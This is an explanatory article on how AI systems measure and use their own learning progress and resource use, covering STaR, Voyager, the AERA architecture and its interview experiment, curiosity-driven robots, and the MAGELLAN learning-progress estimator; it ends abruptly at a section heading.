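# Self-inspection in AI systems: how they measure and use their own learning and resource use

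## What self-inspection means and how to recognise it

Self-inspection in an AI system means measuring its own learning or resource use (time, computation, memory or money) and using the result to guide further learning. People do this without much thought. For example, a piano student has an hour a day to practise. After a few weeks, she notices that her scales have stopped getting faster, while her sight-reading improves with every session. She also notices that weekly lessons cost more than she can comfortably afford. So she cuts the scales to ten minutes, spends the rest of the hour on sight-reading, and takes a lesson every other week.

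With most AI systems, engineers choose the training data, monitor the errors, and decide when to stop or change course. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts. Experiments are needed to show how much of this work a system can take over and whether it learns better as a result, and the answers depend a good deal on what counts as the system doing the work itself.

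Researchers rarely use the word "self-inspection". They mostly write about metacognition, and sometimes about reflection or meta-control. In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking or learning. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) trace two lines of research. Psychologists from the 1970s to the 1990s described a higher level of thought that observes and steers a lower one. From around 1990, computer scientists working on "metareasoning" studied what resources a further step of computation would use and whether it would be worth taking. Self-inspection draws on both. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which breaks intelligence into testable abilities, includes "judgments of learning" and the selection of learning strategies, such as no longer studying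 material one already knows well.

Dupoux and colleagues use the term "meta-control" for a proposed controller, System M, that would monitor signals such as prediction error and learning gain and switch a machine between ways of learning. They call it a blueprint. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale and the University of California, Irvine, found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. It also found that many papers apply the word to a model simply revising its answer. The word "metacognition" in a title is therefore weak evidence that a system inspects its own learning.

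### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

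Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It can still respond to new text, such as notes from an earlier attempt, but the text changes only its temporary state. The distinction between changing weights and changing temporary state matters in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026).

An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Today that usually means a language model inside a harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic large language model as a language model plus a harness. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the term "harness" has spread without a single definition, and some writers keep the older word "scaffold" for whatever they assemble before the model runs.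 The harness often manages money and time as well, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes stopping conditions and budget control among the harness's functions. A harness that stops a model after a fixed number of tokens measures resource use, but the model has no part in the decision.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems or the same system at different times. A held-out test uses tasks that the system did not see while learning. Without one, a rising score may only mean that the system has memorised the answers.

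### Knowledge, planning and evaluation

*Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, divides metacognitive learning into three parts and illustrates them with an athlete who takes up a new sport. Metacognitive knowledge covers one's own abilities, the demands of the task and the available ways of learning. The athlete knows that they have good endurance but poor agility, that the new sport requires ball handling, and that mastering the fundamentals first worked well in the old one. In metacognitive planning, the athlete uses this knowledge to decide what to learn and how to learn it, and draws up a programme of drills. In metacognitive evaluation, the athlete tracks how many passes succeed during practice, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping. The athlete then uses the results to update both the knowledge and the plan.

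Either people or the agent itself can do the work in this scheme. Liu and van der Schaar observe that in most self-improving systems, people have done much of it in advance by fixing the pool of tasks, the rule for choosing among them, the training method and the measure of success. Control of learning is extrinsic in that case, and intrinsic when the agent makes the decisions that shape its own learning. Liu and van der Schaar consider intrinsic control necessary for lasting self-improvement.

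Two of their case studies show the difference. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), had a language model improve its reasoning by learning from its own written attempts. They began with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a few worked examples, and a large set of questions with known answers but no reasoning. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
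2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept, with the hints stripped out, and the next round begins with the improved model.

The model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge. This was 12.5 points higher than the same model fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger.

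The model learns from text it wrote, but it has no part in measuring its progress. Zelikman and colleagues supplied the questions and the answer key, set the amount of training (40 steps in the first round, then 20% more each round), and decided to stop when they saw accuracy level off, a decision the piano student makes for herself. Liu and van der Schaar therefore class the control of learning in STaR as largely extrinsic.

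*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the work to the agent, which plays Minecraft, a video game with no set goal in which players gather materials and craft tools. Before each new task, the harness sends the language model GPT-4 a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, a list of the tasks it has completed and failed, and an instruction to choose varied tasks that aren't too hard. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes code to carry it out, and a separate instance of GPT-4 judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the code goes into a skill library for later use. If the attempt still fails after four rounds of revision, the agent moves on to another task. GPT-4's weights never change, so Dupoux and colleagues' remark that deployed models "learn essentially nothing" is fair as a description of weights, but an agent like this one does accumulate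 skills in files.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. When they chose its tasks at random instead of letting it choose them, it found 93% fewer items. Voyager also did worse with a handwritten curriculum, which Liu and van der Schaar take as a sign that agents benefit from directing their own learning.

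Self-inspection may well help the agent, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-4's choices draw on its general knowledge of Minecraft, the agent's present surroundings, and the record of past successes and failures. Only that record concerns the agent's own learning. Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six components of the system in turn, but never removed the record alone, so its contribution is unknown.

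Voyager also never revises how it learns. The agent picks its tasks, but Wang and colleagues designed the cycle of proposing, coding, checking and storing. Voyager doesn't manage its own budget either. The prompt for choosing tasks includes the character's hunger but not the price of a call to GPT-4. The researchers gave some of the work to GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 cost fifteen times as much.

People wrote Voyager's prompt, including the line about avoiding tasks that are too hard. If people program an agent to plan its learning, how can the planning be intrinsic? Liu and van der Schaar answer in a footnote with what they call a functional autonomy view. Since every agent owes its start to people, the test is who exercises control during learning. For example, a student still directs her own practice when she keeps a practice diary and acts on it, even if her teacher taught her to do so.

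This works for clear cases but is harder to apply when a fixed rule inside the system makes the decision. Dupoux and colleagues would hardwire the core of System M and still speak of autonomous learning, whereas Liu and van der Schaar treat fixed, human-designed loops as the typical form of extrinsic control. The answer also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, fine-tuning counts as self-modification only if "the system" includes the machinery that does the training. Counting a fixed procedure as extrinsic, even when it runs inside the harness, at least avoids classifying every program with a stopping rule as a self-directed learner. Many systems will still fall in between, and Liu and van der Schaar describe a spectrum that includes arrangements in which people set the broad goals and the agent manages its learning within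 them.

Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), sets a stricter standard. After its initial training, a continually self-improving AI must keep adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophically forgetting what it could already do. It must also generate its own training signal, gain more from that signal than it could from existing human-made data, and choose its own learning algorithm. Voyager doesn't meet this standard because GPT-4's weights never change, and STaR doesn't because its designers chose the algorithm. Yang's conditions don't mention self-measurement, but a system probably couldn't choose well among learning algorithms without checking how each one had worked.

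### What self-inspection is not

Self-inspection differs from the ability to report one's current thoughts, which researchers usually call introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it with the same amount of computation or less. Self-inspection doesn't require this privileged access. An agent inspects itself if it reads a log of its failures, which anybody could read, and then practises what it failed at. Even a perfectly accurate report of an inner state is not self-inspection if it leads to nothing. Similarly, Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognition only if its result is available for later evaluation or control, and they add that none of this implies consciousness. *Autoreflection* (2026) makes the contrast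 with telemetry, since a spacecraft can transmit its fuel level all day without drawing any conclusion from it.

Checking a single answer doesn't count as self-inspection either. A model that rereads its solution and corrects an arithmetic mistake has improved that solution, but it may make the same mistake again. Liu and van der Schaar put Reflexion, a method in which an agent uses feedback on a failed attempt to do better at the same task, in this category. A system reflecting on its learning would consider something broader, such as whether the last fifty practice problems were worth the effort, or whether fine-tuning had worked better than taking notes.

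Tuning by an outside optimiser is the hardest case to distinguish from self-inspection. Training always involves measurement, since the weights change in response to errors. An engineer who sees the error level off and changes the training settings is doing roughly what the piano student does, but on the network's behalf. Software can take over from the engineer. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a controller that monitors a training run and makes limited corrections to it. This doesn't make the network itself self-inspecting, although one could argue that the network and controller together are.

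Self-improvement isn't enough to show self-inspection either. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines self-improvement as lasting change that an agent makes using signals from its own activity. STaR arguably fits that definition, but it involves almost no self-inspection.

### Four questions to ask of any system

What does the system measure? Who or what computes the measurement? Does the result change later learning? Does the system do better than the same system without the measurement?

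The different things a system can measure about itself support different decisions. Competence is the probability that a system succeeds at a given goal at a given moment, and learning progress is the change in competence over a stretch of practice. A system that tracks only its competence can't distinguish a task it is about to master from one it can't learn, since it fails at both. If it tracks learning progress but not resource use, it may consume a lot of resources for a small gain.

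Who computes the measurement shows how far the system depends on outside help. STaR needs an answer key, so it cannot check its answers where nobody has written one. Voyager uses GPT-4's own judgements and can work without a key, but some of those judgements are wrong. For example, the checker sometimes did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such an error goes straight into the record the agent uses to choose its next task.

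Self-inspection differs from only displaying a measurement because its result changes later learning. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites work in which a language model falls short of this, because it carries information that predicts its own success or failure but doesn't adapt its behaviour.

The most demanding test compares a system with a version of itself that lacks self-inspection. Measuring takes time and computation that could have gone into practice, so a system might inspect itself, act on what it finds, and end up no better off. Liu and van der Schaar suggest looking at how fast an agent gains new abilities or improves on held-out tasks, but they concede that this is only indirect evidence of good metacognition, because agents can improve for other reasons. A fair comparison therefore removes only self-inspection and gives both versions the same time and computation. For Voyager,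 that would mean keeping GPT-4, the skill library and the description of the surroundings, and blanking out only the list of completed and failed tasks.

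## AERA, a system built to examine its own knowledge

Voyager's designers put a record of its successes and failures in its prompt. Ten years earlier, Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel and colleagues at Reykjavik University and several other European institutions had built AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which keeps a score for every rule it learns. AERA's knowledge consists of small rules, potentially thousands, which it writes, tests and deletes while it runs. "Reflective" refers to this access to its own workings. "Autocatalytic" means, roughly, that the system produces its own parts, and "endogenous" that it acts from its own goals and knowledge.

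### Why a general learner might need self-inspection

In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson lists the work that designers normally do for a learning system, such as finding worthwhile tasks, defining each task's inputs and outputs, and retraining the system when the task changes. Outside the lab, a system without designers at hand would have to do all of this itself, and would also have to evaluate and improve its own methods. Thórisson argues that it can't look for better ways to reach its goals unless it can analyse how it reaches them now, and he calls this analysis "self-inspection".

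He calls the usual way of building AI "constructionist" because people assemble the parts by hand. He proposes a "constructivist" AI instead, in which people supply a small seed of code and goals and the system grows from it. The term "constructivist" alludes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge.

Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, turned this outlook into an argument. The hypothesis is that a system can't learn many kinds of things without a teacher unless it generates explanations. These are explanations for its own use, which it need never tell anyone. In compressed form, the argument runs:

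1. A general learner meets things its designers did not foresee, and it can observe and change only some of the world's variables. Part of what it concludes will be wrong, so its knowledge must be open to revision.
2. For a while, it will hold rival hypotheses about the same thing. Its learning succeeds only if such conflicts become fewer on average.
3. To reduce the conflicts, it must compare the hypotheses by how useful they are for its goals. The comparison requires arguments for and against each one, and a coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
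4. To compare hypotheses on demand, it must be able to pick them out and examine them separately. This requires reflection, meaning that the learner has access to its own knowledge and to how its earlier learning went.

One of Thórisson's examples is the claim that flamingos are pink because of the carotene in their food. A learner can test this by changing a flamingo's diet. If the colour fades, the learner has a reason to prefer this hypothesis to one that says diet makes no difference.

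A learner with limited experience will almost certainly make mistakes and hold conflicting ideas. The claim that it must form arguments to choose between those ideas is weaker, since a system could perhaps keep whichever hypothesis predicts better without forming a reason for its choice. Thórisson considers the objection that general learning might work by some method other than reasoning. He replies that information arrives piecemeal, so the learner has to revise one piece of its knowledge at a time in the light of others, and that whatever process ranks the options for each revision is "the functional equivalent of a reasoning process". This reply defends the claim by broadening the meaning of "reasoning". If any ranking of hypotheses by evidence counts as reasoning, a table of success rates may be enough, and the hypothesis he defends rules out much less than it first seemed to.

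Thórisson also says that a rabbit relies on explanations when it avoids danger and finds its way through a forest, but that it need not be able to inspect the processes that produce them. Yet his abstract says that general learning requires a learner to be able to explicitly inspect its "prior learning progress". If the rabbit manages without this, then at least some fairly general learning doesn't need it. Thórisson does allow that reflection comes in degrees. His strongest point is that a learner must be able to find and revise individual pieces of its knowledge. This doesn't show that it must also review its own learning, although doing so could still help.

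Artificial neural networks also challenge the hypothesis, since they learn without explicit arguments. Thórisson replied in 2021 that no neural network yet learned cumulatively, because its training ends before its use begins, and that networks can't isolate the separate pieces of what they know. He left open the possibility that modified networks might do both. Voyager goes part of the way, since it puts a neural network at the centre of a system that stores its knowledge as a library of separable skills. Thórisson leaves the empirical basis of the hypothesis to future research, and AERA is the nearest thing to a test of it.

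### How AERA learns

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA's design in detail. People write a fixed core program, called the executive, a few top-level goals ("drives") and some starting rules, and the system learns the rest. It can't rewrite the part that manages its drives, because the designers wanted their constraints to stay in force.

Nivel and colleagues call the rules "models". A model links two patterns in the form "if A, then B". When A occurs, the model predicts B within a certain time. When B is a goal, the model makes A a subgoal. AERA therefore uses the same models for prediction and planning. Chains of models connect a drive at the top with a command such as "move hand" at the bottom.

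Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records this in the same format as data from a microphone or a motion sensor, so models can describe other models. Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has to get to Reykjavik University by bus. It starts with a model that any bus will get it there, whatever the bus's colour, line number or licence plate. After two yellow line 19 buses with different plates get there, the system adds a condition that the model works for yellow buses on line 19, whatever their plates. Yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 then fail to get there, so the system adds a condition for when the model doesn't work. It keeps or drops these conditions based on the results of later journeys.

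Each model has a reliability score, which is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions. A model scores 0.5 after one correct prediction out of one, and 0.99 after 99 out of 99. The extra one keeps the scores of untested models low, so the system can add a new model without much risk to its behaviour.

AERA starts learning when a prediction fails, or when it reaches a goal that no model had predicted it would reach. A small program that has been collecting recent inputs discards those that existing models already use. It treats the rest as possible causes, on the rule of thumb that "time precedence indicates causality", and builds new models from them. Many of these models will be wrong, so the system uses their reliability scores to filter them. If a model's score falls below a threshold, its predictions no longer affect the rest of the system,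 but the executive keeps checking them in case its score recovers. If the score falls below a second, lower threshold, the system deletes the model.

AERA chooses between rival hypotheses largely by counting how often each has been right. It identifies individual hypotheses and keeps evidence about each, as Thórisson's argument requires, but its "argument" for preferring one model to another can be only a difference between their success rates.

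AERA always has more to do than it has time for. It breaks its work into small jobs, each of which applies one program to one input, and a scheduler runs the jobs with the highest priority. For a job that makes a prediction, the priority is the product of three numbers:

priority = utility of the model × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input

Utility reflects how much the model matters to the system's current goals, urgency rises as a deadline approaches, and likelihood is the system's confidence in the input. Halving any one of these halves the job's priority. A job whose priority stays too low may wait until its deadline has passed, and the scheduler then cancels it. AERA therefore works only on its most pressing goals when computing power is short. It follows up more speculative ideas when it has power to spare.

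Learning competes for the same processing time, and AERA measures its own learning most directly when setting the priority of this work. It tracks a success rate for each class of predictions and compares the current rate with the best so far. If the rate has fallen by more than a set threshold, the priority of learning about that class rises in proportion to the fall. For example, a fall from 90% to 70% raises the priority by an amount proportional to 0.2. For goals, the priority rises when success increases without explanation, because the system has then begun to achieve something without knowing how.

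This is self-inspection in the full sense, but it is narrow. The formula for predictions gives no boost to a class that has been right 40% of the time from the start, because that class has never done better. AERA therefore attends to skills that have slipped, but not to those it has always been bad at, which a student would also want to work on. People chose the formula and the system can't change it, so control of learning is extrinsic in this respect, although the numbers come from AERA's own experience.

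The executive also measures how well the system is keeping up, including missed deadlines and the share of jobs cancelled. AERA (or a second copy supervising the first) could use these figures to respond to overload by requiring more reliable models or lowering the priority of some drives. Nivel and colleagues had this higher level of self-control working but did not use it in their main experiment.

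### Saving resources, and why a machine might be curious

Self-compilation is AERA's way of performing a familiar skill with fewer resources. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) explains it with the example of a person learning to tie shoelaces, who may need ten seconds at first and three seconds after some practice. She knows nothing new about knots, but she no longer has to think through each step.

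AERA looks for a chain of models that has proved useful and reliable. It writes ordinary program code that does the same computation, compiles the code and links it into the running system. It then moves the original models to disk. The compiled version runs faster and uses less working memory, but the system needs some extra disk space. AERA can no longer examine or revise the individual steps in the compiled version. If the compiled skill stops working properly, the system can bring the original models back and refine them. For this reason, Steunebrink and colleagues would compile only skills that have already worked well.

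Self-compilation is part of a broader argument that limited resources give a machine reason to be effective, efficient and curious. Steunebrink and colleagues count three basic resources: energy, time and input. Input counts as a resource because no machine can observe everything at once, so it must choose what to attend to. A machine is efficient if it reduces its energy use and effective if it reduces its time use. It learns when it finds a shorter description of its input, because it can only shorten the description by finding regularities.

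In this account, curiosity is the drive to find such regularities. The machine rewards itself in proportion to how fast the description of its observations shrinks. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 bits to store a series of observations, then finds a pattern that lets it store them in 700. Its reward comes from the 300 bits saved. It gets no reward for pure noise or for observations whose patterns it has already found, because it can't shorten the description of either.

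The three drives support one another. What a machine discovers while exploring can save time and energy on later tasks, leaving more of both for exploration. But this works only if later tasks resemble what the machine has explored, and if exploring isn't too dangerous. Steunebrink and colleagues state both assumptions, and much of their argument depends on them. Exploration uses time and energy now, so if discoveries rarely proved useful again, a machine trying to save resources would do better to explore less.

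Steunebrink and colleagues propose dividing a machine's day into three activities called Work, Play and Dream. During Work, the machine pursues its users' goals with what it already knows. During Play, it explores, with a person nearby to stop it if necessary. During Dream, it is disconnected from the world while it processes stored surprises, compiles skills and invents goals for the next round of Play. They suggest that AERA could choose what to explore by finding models whose reliability is changing quickly and testing them. They admit that searching through the models takes time, so self-inspection uses some of the resources it is supposed to save. They report no measurements of how much self-compilation saves or how well the schedule works.

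### The interview experiment

The main evidence for AERA comes from S1, an agent that Nivel and colleagues built on AERA to learn how to take part in an interview. Two people talked in a simulated video conference, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software transcribed their speech and recorded its pitch and pauses. S1 received these data in real time and afterwards took the place of either the interviewer or the interviewee.

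S1 started with a seed that contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and categories such as an object's type, its colour and the speaker's role. The seed also included models of what the commands do and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which in practice meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

In a pilot experiment, the interviewer used a small fixed grammar to ask the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres around the table. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or roughly 17 turns of conversation. It learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture and that "it" refers to the object that currently matters most. It also learned that an interviewer can get an object moved by asking somebody else to move it.

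The main experiment was much harder. The objects were a can, a glass bottle, a plastic bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube, and the conversation was about recycling them. The vocabulary grew to 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. This time it watched for about 20 hours, or about 8,000 turns. It then took both roles in interviews, and each recording lasted tens of minutes. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in either experiment.

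A further test gives some idea of how far S1 could generalise. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt the interviewee when time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately spent too long on the early questions, which S1 had never seen. It predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

To judge success, Nivel and colleagues inspected the videos for mistakes and ran a statistical analysis to find sequences of events that recur with similar timing, such as a question, a glance at the table and a reply. They compared three conditions: two people talking, S1 as interviewer, and S1 as interviewee. One pattern of 49 events appeared in all three conditions and covered 77% of their combined time. S1's turn-taking seemed slightly slower than people's, and its repertoire was somewhat smaller.

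Making no errors is impressive for a system that started with so little language, but S1 was tested only after it could accurately predict all the main types of event from observation. It had watched two of its developers and was then tested with one of them. They improvised, but they knew which behaviours the experiment was meant to produce. The timing analysis shows that S1 acted at the right moments and in the right order. The team itself judged from the videos whether its answers were appropriate.

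The experiment provides even less evidence about self-inspection. S1 needed some record of which models were reliable, so in that sense self-measurement was essential. But Nivel and colleagues did not compare S1 with a version that ignored changes in its success rates when deciding what to learn. That version could have kept the same models, scores and scheduler but replaced the learning boost with a constant. If it had needed much more than 20 hours, the comparison would have shown that the boost was useful.

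Nivel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. S1 depended entirely on observation and learned only from surprises, so it had trouble with causes it could not see. It could not form a hypothesis and run an experiment to test it. They had tried having AERA make exploratory movements, as a baby does, but excluded the technique from S1 because the designers had to write the goals for these movements by hand. The models could express only linear relations between quantities and had to approximate more complicated ones. Nivel and colleagues also said it was too early to claim that the approach would scale, which they considered necessary for showing self-improvement in general. They expected self-compilation to help with scaling.

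### AERA since 2013

Later work has moved towards the active learning that S1 lacked. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) gave AERA a way to reason by analogy. When the system meets a new situation, it works out which similarities to familiar ones matter for its goal, proposes new cause-and-effect models, and tests them by acting. Sheikhlar and Thórisson evaluated the method on a motor-skill learning task. Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), which Thórisson supervised, covers the wider topic.

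The project is still running in 2026. Its website, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, describes a system under development, funded by the technology company Cisco since 2019. The site now also expands the name as Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. It presents AERA as the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement, but offers no comparison with other systems to support this. Thórisson's university page lists "life-long scalability" among the features AERA has demonstrated. That claim goes well beyond the 2013 report, and a motor-skills task isn't enough to support it.

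There is little independent evidence about AERA. Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding (2020), in *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning*, named it as one of two systems known to have applied accumulated knowledge to new tasks, but added that nobody had yet analysed how well either does it. Two papers by researchers elsewhere discuss AERA's design, but neither repeats the interview experiment. Johnston's *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) covers it in a review of constructivist systems. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) likens its self-rewriting rules to AERA's but finds some of AERA's specific commitments hard to combine with other methods. The project's list of papers, OpenAERA's *Publications*, consists mostly of work by the Reykjavik researchers and includes nothing presented as an outside replication. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence for S1 comes from the people who built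 it.

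## Learning progress, from curious robots to MAGELLAN

Steunebrink and colleagues wanted AERA to be curious about patterns it could still learn and to ignore noise. Noise is a problem for any program that explores by looking for surprises. Such a program has a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and it receives a reward whenever a prediction is wrong. The reward leads it to explore parts of the world it can't yet predict. As its predictions there improve, the reward shrinks and the program moves on.

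This works until the program meets something random. A robot that watches static on a television can never learn to predict the next image, so its errors stay large and it keeps getting rewarded for watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give another example, a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

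### Rewarding the reduction of error

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified this flaw in his own earlier design and proposed rewarding changes in error instead. He added a second network that learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. The program is rewarded when this reliability improves. Static on a screen stays just as unpredictable after an hour, so the program soon gets no reward for watching it.

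Schmidhuber tested the program in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions to the program were random and others followed fixed rules. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the program explored at random, because the program stopped visiting places where the model couldn't improve. Schmidhuber did not compare rewarding progress with rewarding error, so the experiment shows that directed exploration helped but not how much of the gain came from the new reward.

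Oudeyer and colleagues built a system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, that makes that comparison only within similar situations. Otherwise, a robot could earn rewards just by switching activities. If it stopped trying to grip a ball, which it predicts badly, and looked at a blank wall, which it predicts well, its average error would drop although it had learned nothing. The system divides the robot's experience into regions and splits a region in two when it has collected too many examples there. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The robot usually chooses the action that leads to the region where errors have recently fallen fastest, and sometimes acts at random.

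They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then predicted how far away the toy would be. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In a third range the toy stood still, and the distance depended on the robot's own movements. After about 250 actions the robot concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump. Once it could predict those, it moved on to the pitches that left the toy still. It rarely used the pitches that made the toy move at random.

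In 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned how its movements affected the distance about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. The random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions, while the curious one was practicing with the easy pitches. The curious robot also beat a version that used the same regions and predictors but chose actions with the largest expected error. This is good evidence that measuring progress helps, since the two versions differed only in how they used their record of errors.

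A second experiment used Sony's robot dog AIBO, placed on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to hit. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite. Three on-off sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first looked around, then bit and hit at nothing in particular, and only later directed each movement at the right toy. Each run took nearly a day, so they built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful hitting in 78% of runs, but it passed through the full sequence of stages in only 34%. The researchers did not compare these runs with another version of the system. They also chose the sensors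 and movements themselves, so the robot could not choose which variables to learn about.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem, and again proposes rewarding improvement in the model instead of error.

### From progress to a practice schedule

The robots measured how well they predicted the world. An agent with goals can apply the same idea to its competence. If P<sub>t</sub>(g) is its competence at goal g after t practice episodes, then its learning progress over the next k episodes is

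learning progress = P<sub>t+k</sub>(g) − P<sub>t</sub>(g)

This is future competence minus present competence, which the agent can't know when it chooses what to practise. To find out, it would have to practise every goal for k episodes and compare the results, and by then it would have spent the time it was trying to save. Most systems therefore use the progress already made:

estimated progress = P<sub>t</sub>(g) − P<sub>t−k</sub>(g)

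The substitution assumes that skills which have been improving will go on improving for a while.

Suppose an agent has three goals. Its competence at goal A has risen from 0.20 to 0.35 and at goal B from 0.90 to 0.91, while it has never succeeded at goal C. The changes are 0.15, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each change by the total gives the goal's share of practice. The agent follows these shares 80% of the time and picks a goal at random the other 20%, so the random picks give each goal 6.7% of all practice.

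| Goal | Competence before | Competence now | Absolute change | Share by progress | Share with 20% random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 93.75% | 81.7% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6.25% | 11.7% |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 6.7% |

Without random choice, the agent would never practise C, so it would never discover that it could make progress there. The numbers can't show whether C is impossible or merely too hard for now.

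The table uses absolute learning progress, which ignores the sign of the change. If competence at B had fallen from 0.90 to 0.75, the change would also count as 0.15, and B would get as much practice as A. AERA's formula for predictions also gave higher priority to skills that had declined, but absolute progress counts both declines and improvements. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) adds that such measures are usually based only on immediate performance. An agent that fails a task at first but adapts quickly might be better judged by its performance after a few attempts.

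Random variation can also look like progress. An agent with a constant 50% success rate may succeed in four of ten attempts and then six of the next ten, an apparent gain of 0.2. Because absolute progress counts drops as positive too, random drops don't cancel out random gains. Reliable estimates need many attempts at each goal, so an agent with thousands of goals needs a very large number of attempts.

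### How MAGELLAN estimates its progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a language-model agent whose goals are written in ordinary language. One existing method regularly stops training to test the agent on every goal. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes per practice episode. Another method takes less computation because it updates the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it, but it misses any transfer between goals. For example, an agent that has learned to grow carrots can probably grow tomatoes too, even if it has never tried. A third method tracks progress by groups of goals, but it needs experts to sort the goals, and it hides differences within groups and transfer between them.

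MAGELLAN instead trains a competence estimator, which predicts how likely the agent is to succeed at any goal, including goals it has never tried. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a goal and succeeds or fails. MAGELLAN records the goal and the result, and keeps the latest 5,000 records.
2. The estimator reads a goal with a description of the scene, and outputs a probability of success. Training adjusts it to fit the recorded results, with more weight on recent ones.
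3. Whenever training changes the estimator, MAGELLAN saves a copy of its weights. It keeps the last 100 copies.
4. To measure progress on a goal, MAGELLAN runs both the newest and the oldest copy on it and takes the absolute difference between their answers.
5. It chooses the next goal with a probability proportional to this difference. Some choices are random. Their share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

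In symbols, if C<sub>new</sub> and C<sub>old</sub> are the two copies, then

absolute learning progress on g = |C<sub>new</sub>(g) − C<sub>old</sub>(g)|

If the old copy gives "grow tomato" a 25% chance of success and the new one gives it 60%, the estimated progress is 0.35, even if the agent hasn't tried to grow a tomato in the meantime.

The training in step 2 penalises confident mistakes. If the estimator gave a goal a success probability of p, the penalty is −log p when the agent succeeds and −log(1 − p) when it fails. When the agent fails, the penalty is about 2.3 if the estimator had predicted a 90% chance of success, but about 0.1 if it had predicted 10%.

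The estimator can generalise because it is built on a language model. When training raises its estimate for one goal, its estimates for goals with similar descriptions also rise. A plain-language summary on the website of ICML, the conference that published *MAGELLAN*, compares this to how learning to ride a bicycle helps a person learn to ride a motorcycle.

The agent and the estimator start from the same language model, but each has its own small set of additional trainable weights. Gaven and colleagues tested three other arrangements. In one, the agent and the estimator shared the additional weights, and the agent learned more slowly and never mastered the hardest goals. In another, the estimator had to use the original model's representation of the goals unchanged, and the agent got no further than the second of four levels. The estimator therefore had to learn which goals were alike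 for this particular agent, because knowledge of language was not enough.

MAGELLAN estimates the agent's competence from a record of goals and results, without examining the agent's internals. This still counts as self-inspection, because the estimate directly determines what the agent practises next.

### The Little-Zoo experiments

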